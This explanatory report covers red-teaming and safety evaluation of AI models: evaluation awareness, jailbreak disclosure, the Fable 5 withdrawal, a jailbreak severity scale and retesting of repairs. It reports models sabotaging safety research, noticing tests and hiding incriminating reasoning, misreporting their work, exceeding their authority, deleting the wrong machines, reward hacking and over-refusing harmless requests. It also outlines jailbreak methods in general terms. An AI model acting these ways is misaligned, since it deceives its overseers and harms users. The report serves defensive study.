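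The simulation also leaves out adaptive attackers. It gives the new model a message that somebody wrote to the old one and stops after a single answer, whereas a real attacker would read the answer and try something else. People can't develop jailbreaks for a model until they can use it, so the simulation may underestimate how common misuse will be once attackers have had a few weeks to practise. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red teaming for reasons like these.

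Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the test. Williams and colleagues tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to decide between two similar products.

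### When the model recognises a test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would with real users. This ability, called evaluation awareness, could make a model look safer before release than after.

A model that takes its surroundings to be fake may also fail more often because it is careless, as Anthropic's models were when they attacked real organisations. Testers therefore can't assume that every failure rate measured before release is too low.

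Most traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. In every group of traditional tests, it classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, often because of simple clues such as exam-style questions. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. This is a considerable advantage of deployment simulation, since the replayed conversations seem almost indistinguishable from real use to a model.

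Evaluators more often measure awareness by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. UK AISI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol while testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The model showed awareness in 3.2% of cases in ordinary research tasks, and in 9% of cases in tasks where sabotage was already under way and the model had to continue. It actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs.

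The model wrote that it suspected a test in 9% of runs. This couldn't have distorted the result much if the model would otherwise have behaved in those runs as it did in the rest. Even if it never sabotaged anything in those runs, the sabotage rate in the rest would be only about 1.1%. The estimate would be much less reliable if the model had also recognised the test in many other runs without writing it down.

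Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Sol might notice tests less often, which would make the results more trustworthy. But as OpenAI acknowledges, Sol might also notice them just as often without showing it, which would make the results less trustworthy.

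When asked, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the transcripts from tests for scheming as tests, but its reasoning had mentioned a test in only 26.8% of them. A low rate of mentions therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise a test. Some of this gap involves no concealment, because a model may not think about whether it is in a test until somebody asks.

A model can also notice that it is being tested without understanding what the test is for. In one of Apollo's assessments of whether Sol would hide its abilities, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Its behaviour might still have changed, but not necessarily in a way that made it look good.

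How often a model mentions tests in its written reasoning may become a less useful measure with newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a later model mentions tests less often, evaluators will need other evidence before treating this as an improvement. They could compare how it behaves in a realistic test and in an obviously artificial version of the same task.

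Evaluation awareness probably explains little of the difference between the UK AISI and FAR.AI results on GPT-5.6, because an external classifier blocks or allows a message regardless of whether the main model detects that it is being tested. Awareness matters more for safety tests, where the result depends mostly on the model's own behavior.

### What developers and outsiders publish

Developers decide which of their own findings to make public. The safeguards section of the GPT-5.6 system card summarises an internal report, and OpenAI says it left out details that might help attackers. That is a good reason to omit details, but readers can't check whether it explains every omission. Developers also have a commercial reason to emphasise flaws they have already fixed.

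OpenAI's card includes some unflattering results, such as UK AISI's repeated jailbreaks and Sol's greater tendency to exceed its instructions. The most useful entries let readers check the developer's account. For instance, OpenAI summarises METR's evaluation but also links to METR's full report.

Outsiders have the opposite bias, because a successful jailbreak attracts attention and a week of failed attempts rarely seems worth writing up. Suppose 40 teams each spend a week attacking the same product and two of them break it. If only those two publish, the public will see two tests, both successful, although 95% of the teams failed.

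Biases in the public evidence can make a product look worse after release even if it hasn't changed. Before release, most of the evidence comes from a developer that has fixed the flaws it describes, while much of the later evidence comes from people whose attacks worked. FAR.AI's results are more informative than most because it published its failures against Fable 5 and Sol as well as its successes against Grok and Gemini. However, it says it withheld some attacks, so the published results are incomplete.

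Publication delays also complicate the comparison. Researchers may wait 90 days after telling a developer about a flaw before they publish it. The teams that extracted training data from ChatGPT and books from four commercial models did this. By the time a finding is published, the developer may have fixed the flaw or replaced the model. Anyone comparing findings from before and after release should therefore sort them by test date and model version, because a flaw found before a release may be published after it.

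Testers can reduce these biases by registering a test in advance. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and scoring rules for GPT-5.4 before they looked at its real failure rates. Readers can therefore see that the main hypothesis failed, and that the researchers revised their forecasts on 20 April, after the model's release but before seeing the outcomes. The researchers later corrected two mistakes that had made their method look better than it was. The simulation beat the benchmark of hard cases in 8 of 9 categories before the corrections and in 6 after them.

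A red team could preregister a test without revealing its attacks. It would register the model version, the testers' access, the budget and the rule for counting a success, and promise to publish the result whatever it is.

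## Reporting findings and deciding what to fix first

Testers who work for the developer or under contract to it know whom to tell about a flaw, as do the government institutes that test models before release. Everyone else depends on a public reporting channel, which often doesn't exist for jailbreaks.

### Where findings go

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google points people to the feedback buttons in its products, but these have no field for describing a method, and Google doesn't promise a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence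 that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept grading against criteria they can't see. Anthropic also runs an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding to this programme without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic.

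Developers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they fix it, because criminals could use it. But Anthropic's agreement for its weapons bounty requires secrecy even about flaws it has already fixed, and neither company's agreement clearly allows a tester to warn another developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let testers warn governments and other affected developers, and would let them describe their work in general terms after the repair or a fixed period. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert.

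Both men have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and he complains that companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables. They suspect that some developers ignore reports because a written record of a known flaw could help someone sue them. This is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

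One longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and coordinate publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, although developers can choose not to engage.

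A jailbreak is harder to publish safely than a software flaw because a patch usually removes the flaw, while a variation on a blocked jailbreak may still work on the same model or a competitor's. Testers can name the model, describe the general type of weakness and say when it was fixed, without publishing the prompt.

### From report to deadline

The recipient of a report has to reproduce the flaw, and a few failed attempts don't prove the tester wrong. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, the recipient needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The recipient should first try the model version and settings the tester recorded, then the current version, because the safeguards may have changed since.

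The report then needs to go to someone who can fix the weakness. The housing association's software team, for example, can correct the staff permissions that let a tenant open a neighbour's ticket, while the model's developer could at most make the model less likely to open it. A jailbreak of the model should go to the developer, but the association still has to decide whether to switch off the affected feature while it waits for a fix.

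The deadline for fixing a finding should depend on its severity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to start work on preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms one of the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic gives no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks, although these will make up most of the reports.

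### When the law requires a report

Most red-team findings don't trigger a legal duty to report, because the main duties in the EU and California cover incidents, and a finding may not have hurt anyone yet.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days after learning of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

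California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025 and known as SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. Developers therefore don't have to report deception that a red team provokes on purpose, though they might have to report the same behaviour in everyday work.

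California's law and the European code can treat the same event differently. If an agent breaks into a real company's network and injures nobody, the break-in may fall outside California's definition, but a signatory to the European code must report it within five days if the breach is serious. METR (2025) has released example wording for a developer's safety framework that draws on both, but warns that the wording may not fully comply.

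### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a single report of a jailbreak led to two of the most capable AI models being taken off the market. The developer and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to settle the question.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that Anthropic had made strict enough to block many harmless requests, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

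Researchers at Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the researchers had simply reworded a red-teaming exercise as a request to fix code.

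White House officials told POLITICO that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that chief executive Dario Amodei refused, according to the Ukrainian-language article *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ* in Компьютерное Обозрение. He argued that the flaws were limited and that nobody could make a model completely immune. The Commerce Department responded on 12 June with export controls on both models.

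The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using the two models, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work.

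The comparison is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was harmless. If the vulnerabilities were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, even if the jailbreak could also have let Fable 5 find harder ones. The best check would be to use the same jailbreak on vulnerabilities that only a model of Mythos's ability can find. Anthropic says the jailbreak didn't expose any capabilities at that level, but doesn't describe a test like this.

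Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though this figure doesn't cover variants. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifier also causes more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a false positive in which the classifier moved the writer from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was looking for research on jailbreaks.

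CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier is probably not the only reason the government relented. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

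On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of approved US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access on 1 July.

Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most and called the government's response outsized, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics. It was also wary of Anthropic's effort to write rules that the whole industry might have to follow. Anthropic lists Amazon among the partners that helped it review the report and are now drafting a common severity scale. Amazon's participation doesn't mean it considers its own researchers' finding minor.

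### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

Developers have to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to eliminate them all. Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A proof of this kind doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much damage they could do, so developers have to judge each one.

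At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools or weaker models do as well | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
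| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many distinct targets and attack types |
| Ease of weaponisation | Once attackers have the technique, how much effort does an attack take? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it confidential | Already public |

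If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

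Adding scores is reasonable if each point multiplies the risk by roughly the same amount, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. But it also makes the criteria interchangeable, so a point for being easy to find counts as much as a point for giving experts better help. Anthropic offers no data showing that these are worth the same.

The rule about zero also means that a small disagreement about capability gain can matter more than a large one about any other score. Suppose a jailbreak is public, works on almost anything and takes no skill. It is CJS-0 if its capability gain is zero. But if an assessor decides that the gain is one point, the other three scores count, and the jailbreak could rise several levels.

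Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw. Assessors should therefore date their scores and state which tools and models they used for comparison.

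Badly protected models can also lower the scores of jailbreaks on other models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that an attacker refused by one model can turn to another. If a capable competitor is already easy to jailbreak, a new jailbreak on a better-protected model gives attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, so it scores low. The low score may accurately measure the added risk, but it gives every developer a reason to point to the weakest model on the market.

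### Two published findings scored

The ratings below are the author's own illustration. They cover two findings from earlier sections: FAR.AI's universal cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and UK AISI's universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before release.

| Criterion | Grok 4.5, found by FAR.AI | GPT-5.6, found by UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Uncertain, possibly zero | High: they worked on long hacking tasks with no apparent loss of ability |
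| Breadth | High within the requests tested | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly high for single answers; untested for agents | Probably high, since they lasted through long tasks |
| Discoverability | High: the components were public | Low: experts with privileged access found them and reported them privately |
| Likely level | CJS-0 if the gain is zero, otherwise probably one of the upper levels | Probably CJS-3 |

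The Grok jailbreaks look more alarming at first, but FAR.AI's check didn't measure how much they would add to an attacker's capabilities. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of developing one for cyber at $24, and says people could find some of the components in about 15 minutes of searching. FAR.AI compared Grok's answers with content that a jailbroken open-weight model had already produced, so an answer could pass without giving an attacker anything new. Scoring the capability gain would require testing whether the jailbroken Grok outperforms freely available models at real hacking tasks.

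The estimate for GPT-5.6 is based on one of Anthropic's examples. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks would be rated CJS-4. UK AISI's jailbreaks seem similar but weren't public, so CJS-3 is a reasonable guess. The score would rise if somebody posted one online before OpenAI fixed it.

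Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic designed the scale just after making this argument to the government, so the scale unsurprisingly favours its side of the dispute. It is still sensible to rate a jailbreak by what it unlocks beyond the abilities of weaker models, but someone other than the developer should choose the comparison models and the difficulty of the test tasks.

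### Comparison with CVSS and Microsoft's approach

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* groups a flaw's qualities by whether they stay constant, change over time, or depend on a particular user's systems. If nobody supplies information about the last two groups, the calculation uses the worst-case values for them.

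CJS combines constant and changing qualities in one total, which doesn't reflect where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model with autonomous access to a company's production systems. A company that deploys a model therefore can't copy a CJS level straight into its list of priorities.

Organisations often used only the constant part of the CVSS score to decide what to repair first, although it doesn't indicate whether attackers are using a flaw. CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for US federal agencies with a method that considers more of the circumstances. Resilient Cyber describes a score that predicts whether attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days, and says it can help organisations cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work. AI developers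 could try something similar for jailbreaks, since their monitoring should show which techniques people are using.

Kumari's *Explained* says that Microsoft judges a jailbreak by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or an automated action, and not by the technique alone. By this standard, a jailbreak that gets expert hacking advice from a chatbot with no tools might seem minor, because it hasn't affected Microsoft's or its customers' systems. CJS could rate the same jailbreak as critical because of what the attacker might do elsewhere. The developer of a powerful model needs to know about that danger, while a company running an assistant on its own data will usually learn more from Microsoft's approach.

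In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a similar framework for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the framework scores four factors from zero to three, two for severity and two for likelihood. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest, which should reduce the cliff in Anthropic's version. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

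The companies that wrote the framework also develop the models it grades. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to manage such a scale, and suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The author's concern is fair, though he isn't neutral either, because he is a founding member of that project.

### Findings the scale can't rank

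CJS covers help with hacking, so red teams can't use it to rank many of their privacy and safety findings. Anthropic also excludes fraud without a cyber element and prompts that make Claude reveal its system prompt.

| Finding | Why CJS doesn't fit | A better basis for ranking |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored 9.3 on CVSS | The attacker gets a victim's data, not help from the model with hacking | CVSS, adjusted for the data the assistant can reach |
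| ChatGPT reciting strangers' contact details | It gives the attacker no hacking ability | Number of people exposed, and how sensitive the details are |
| A jailbreak for biological weapons | It concerns a different kind of harm | Expert judgement of how much the answers would help |
| GPT-4o flattering users in April 2025 | There is no attacker | How often it happens, to how many people, and with what effect |
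| GPT-5.6 Sol deleting the wrong virtual machines | The user never wanted the harmful action | Rate per task, and whether the user can recover the loss |

Some alternatives cover more subjects. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that accounts for how many models and developers a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. Its test topics include anthrax. The score still applies only when somebody is trying to jailbreak a model, so it wouldn't help with a model that flatters users or deletes files.

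For failures in ordinary use, a developer can start with the expected number of cases. But most people would want it to fix a failure that encourages suicide once a day before one that produces harassment hundreds of times a day. The developer has to weigh the severity of the harm as well as the number of cases, and no formula can replace that judgement. It can at least write down how much weight it gives each kind of harm before it knows which product team those weights will inconvenience.

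### What a developer can do at each stage

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

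Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model had improved in other ways. It completed complex tasks better and was less likely to stop before finishing. These improvements may be related to the failures, because a model that keeps working until it gets past obstacles will sometimes get past one that the user wanted to keep. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, acknowledged that safety and alignment involve a trade-off, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

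A new classifier would probably have been a poor remedy, because whether an action is authorised depends on what the user asked for. The same command can be correct in one task and a serious violation in another. OpenAI plans to look for the cause and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

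GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's independent tracker of AI hazards (0.8% across 25 scenarios), according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. The low rate is encouraging, but a model that avoids such loopholes could still exceed its authority. Without the same test on GPT-6.1 Astra, we also can't tell whether OpenAI's changes helped.

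Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra took nothing from customers, who could keep using GPT-6 Astra. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, people lost a model they had begun to rely on. Acting on the same finding is therefore much less disruptive before release, at least for the public.

| Option | Example | Who pays for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in stages | GPT-5.6, at the government's request | Customers who have to wait | A small group may not reveal rare failures |
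| Cancel the release | GPT-6.1 Astra | Mostly the developer | The model can still cause harm inside the company |
| Patch | Fable 5's new classifier | Users whose harmless requests it blocks | Variants of the attack may still work |
| Restrict access | Mythos 5, from 26 June | Legitimate users left out | The developer has to know who its users are |
| Restore an older version | GPT-4o in April 2025 | Users who lose any improvements | The older version needs to be safer |
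| Withdraw | Fable 5, from 12 June | Every user | Attackers can move to another model |

After release, a patch is usually the least disruptive choice if the weakness is narrow and the developer can test it quickly. Restricting access makes more sense when only some users need the dangerous capability. Withdrawing the model is easiest to justify when the harm is severe, an attack is likely and neither of the other options would work in time.

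A developer also has to build some of these options before it needs them. The order of 12 June restricted Fable 5 only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell them from Americans, so it had to withdraw the model from everyone.

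## Repairing a flaw and checking the repair

A developer can often repair the same flaw in several places. Suppose a tenant has talked a housing association's AI assistant into opening a neighbour's repair ticket. The association could remove the assistant's staff permissions, reword its instructions, train a classifier to catch such requests or close the tenant's account. The model's developer could train it to refuse. Any of these might stop this tenant, but only removing the permissions would protect the tickets even if someone fools the model.

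### Matching the repair to the cause

The table compares the main kinds of repair. The speeds are rough estimates, because a small company may need a month for a repair that a large one makes overnight.

| Repair | Suits | Speed | Side effects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code or configuration change | Software bugs, wrong settings, missing checks | Hours to days | May break other features | The same mistake exists elsewhere, or a later update brings it back |
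| Classifier training | Recognisable kinds of harmful request or answer | Days to weeks | Blocks more harmless requests and may delay answers | A variant looks different enough to get through |
| Model retraining | Bad judgement by the model itself | Weeks to months | May change the model's behaviour on unrelated requests | The model learns the examples but not the general rule |
| Account enforcement | Repeated misuse by the same people | Minutes once someone notices the misuse | Restricts some innocent users | The person opens or steals another account |
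| Reduced permissions | Harm that depends on a tool or on access to data | Hours, or months if the software needs a redesign | Makes some legitimate work slower or impossible | Another route still has the old permissions |

Ordinary software faults are often quick to repair, as with the ChatGPT Agent flaws that OpenAI fixed within one business day. A product's standing instructions are also quick to rewrite. OpenAI puts its rules on when an agent must ask for confirmation in the system message, partly so that it can change them quickly if it finds a problem.

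Instructions are a fairly weak repair, though, because the model may not follow them, and cautious instructions can make it less useful. OpenAI used extra prompts to stop its earlier agents from overwriting users' work. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without those prompts, so that the model could work more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, so the more permanent repair may be slightly less effective.

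A developer can train a classifier to catch a new attack without changing the main model, but the classifier may learn to catch only that attack. Anthropic patched the flaw that let false annotations get past its early classifier, but redesigned its safeguards after testers found a way to encode harmful exchanges. A redesign makes sense if attackers can easily invent new encodings, because the company would otherwise have to patch each one.

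A repair to one model's classifier may not protect the next model. The classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6 Sol's internal activity, for example, look for patterns that differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune them for each model.

Retraining the model is slower and can have wider effects. OpenAI's biology tests, which check the model's own responses without the monitors around it, show why a developer should measure refusals of harmless requests as well as unsafe answers.

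| Model | Safe responses to the most severe requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe responses fell from 10.0% to 3.9%, but the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refused doubled to 30.4%. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, wrong refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, but unsafe responses rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. These are different models, so the safety training may not explain all of the changes. A report that gave only one of the two rates would make either change look entirely good or entirely bad.

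OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to miss the same requests. GPT-6 Astra reached users about two months after the general release of GPT-5.6. It has stronger resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI says extends to longer tasks.

Account enforcement is meant to remove the people exploiting a flaw, but it doesn't fix the flaw. OpenAI can add monitoring or stricter blocking before it suspends or bans an account. Businesses that build on its models can also give each of their users an identifier. If the housing association did this, OpenAI could act against one abusive tenant without cutting off the others.

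OpenAI describes account enforcement as "a coarse tool" because it can affect people doing legitimate security work. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent also lists several ways around it, including using multiple accounts, stealing accounts and returning after a ban. Enforcement works best when the harm takes a long time to carry out. In the card, OpenAI estimates that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months, which gives the company many chances to notice.

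Reducing permissions is the most dependable repair when the harm requires a particular tool or access to particular data. The main danger is failing to reduce them everywhere the assistant uses them. The housing association's assistant also reads a shared inbox, so if it keeps its staff permissions when it handles email, a hidden instruction in a message could still make it open the neighbour's ticket.

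### How OpenAI repaired its biological safeguards

UK AISI's 2025 work on OpenAI's biological safeguards involved several of these repairs. It included more than a dozen vulnerability reports and roughly weekly meetings, so OpenAI could learn that a repair had failed while its engineers still remembered what they had changed.

OpenAI says it repaired flaws by changing the product's engineering, correcting how its systems enforced its policies, and giving its classifiers more training on specific weaknesses. It doesn't mention retraining the main model, which would probably have been too slow for a weekly cycle.

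The cause of a failure matters when choosing a repair. OpenAI had to change the product settings that let content bypass moderation. More classifier training might not have fixed the problem, because a classifier can't block content that never reaches it.

Other attacks reached the monitors but went undetected. OpenAI collected the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found by hand and with automated tools, then used them to improve the monitors and measure their performance. If it trained and tested the monitors on the same jailbreaks, a high score would be weak evidence that they could detect new ones, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept any jailbreaks only for testing. UK AISI's later rounds are better evidence because the testers could look for new attacks on the improved system.

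Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that UK AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI patched them all before releasing it in July. By August, developing such an attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, and UK AISI judged the safeguards to be substantially stronger than before.

This is fairly strong evidence of improvement. The testers had spent months learning how the system worked, so attacks should have become easier to find if OpenAI's repairs had achieved nothing. But OpenAI doesn't give the hours or the number of flags for each round, so it's unclear how much harder the attacks became. Universal attacks were evidently still possible at the end.

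### The order of a retest

A retest should show whether the repair works, what drawbacks it has for ordinary users, and whether it reached the product. A sensible order is as follows.

1. Reproduce the attack on the old version.
2. Repeat it on the repaired version, with the same settings.
3. Try variants that the people who made the repair haven't seen.
4. Tell a fresh team about the repair and give it time to find a way round.
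5. Measure how many harmless requests the system now blocks.
6. Confirm that the tested version is the one the developer releases.
7. Keep the attack and run it on later models.

A team checking a repair can stop early if the original attack still works, because the repair has failed. If the attack no longer works, the team still needs the later steps, since a repair can easily block the reported attack but little else.

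### Repeating the original attack

Running the attack on the old version checks whether the test works. Suppose an attack fails 20 times on the repaired system. The repair may have worked, or the tester may have copied the prompt wrongly, used a different setting or lost access to a tool. If the attack still succeeds on the old version in the same setup, the tester can rule out most of these problems with the test.

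Testers can also use an attack's success rate on the old version to decide how many attempts to make on the repaired one. The tenant's attack from the first section worked in 14 of 20 attempts, and if it still worked that often, 20 failures in a row would be almost impossible. But an attack that works only once in 50 attempts would fail 20 times in a row about 67% of the time even without a repair. The tester would need 149 failures in a row to have 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 50.

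Testers should use the same kind of account for the original and repaired versions. If a tester's account is flagged between the two runs, a model such as Astra may refuse because of the flag, and the repair will look more effective than it is.

It also helps to record which layer stopped each attempt. If the developer retrained a classifier but the log shows the main model refusing every time, the repair is still untested. The tester could switch to a helpful-only model, which would let the requests through to the classifier.

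Developers replace hosted models, so an outsider checking a repair may find that the old version no longer exists. The developer should therefore keep a working copy of the old model and its safeguards until the retest is over.

### Variants and fresh attackers

To check a repair, testers should use variants of the original attack that change the features the repair might depend on, such as the wording, language, format and number of messages. They should also deliver the attack through other channels. If the repair blocks a hostile instruction in an email, the tester can put the same instruction in a maintenance ticket.

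A good way to choose the test attacks is to write variants of the original attack before the repair begins and divide them at random. The engineers get half, and the testers keep the rest hidden. If the repaired system blocks every attack the engineers saw but only 60% of the others, it has mostly learned the examples. Hidden attacks are particularly useful for checking broad claims. Anthropic says its improved classifiers can block disguised content whatever the encoding, which testers can only check with encodings that Anthropic didn't use in training.

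Variants written before the repair still can't be adapted to it. A real attacker who finds an old method blocked will look for what changed and try something else, so the next test needs people who do the same. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

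The people testing a repair should know which layer the developer changed and roughly how. Hiding this would test how quickly they can guess it, which matters less because attackers can often work it out by trial and error. At least some of the testers should also be new to the flaw, because the person who found it may keep returning to the same idea, and the engineers who repaired it may test only the weaknesses they thought of.

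A repair can pass the earlier steps and still leave the system open to a new attack, as with GPT-5.6. OpenAI worked to mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round. The repairs may well have blocked each reported attack without removing the underlying weakness.

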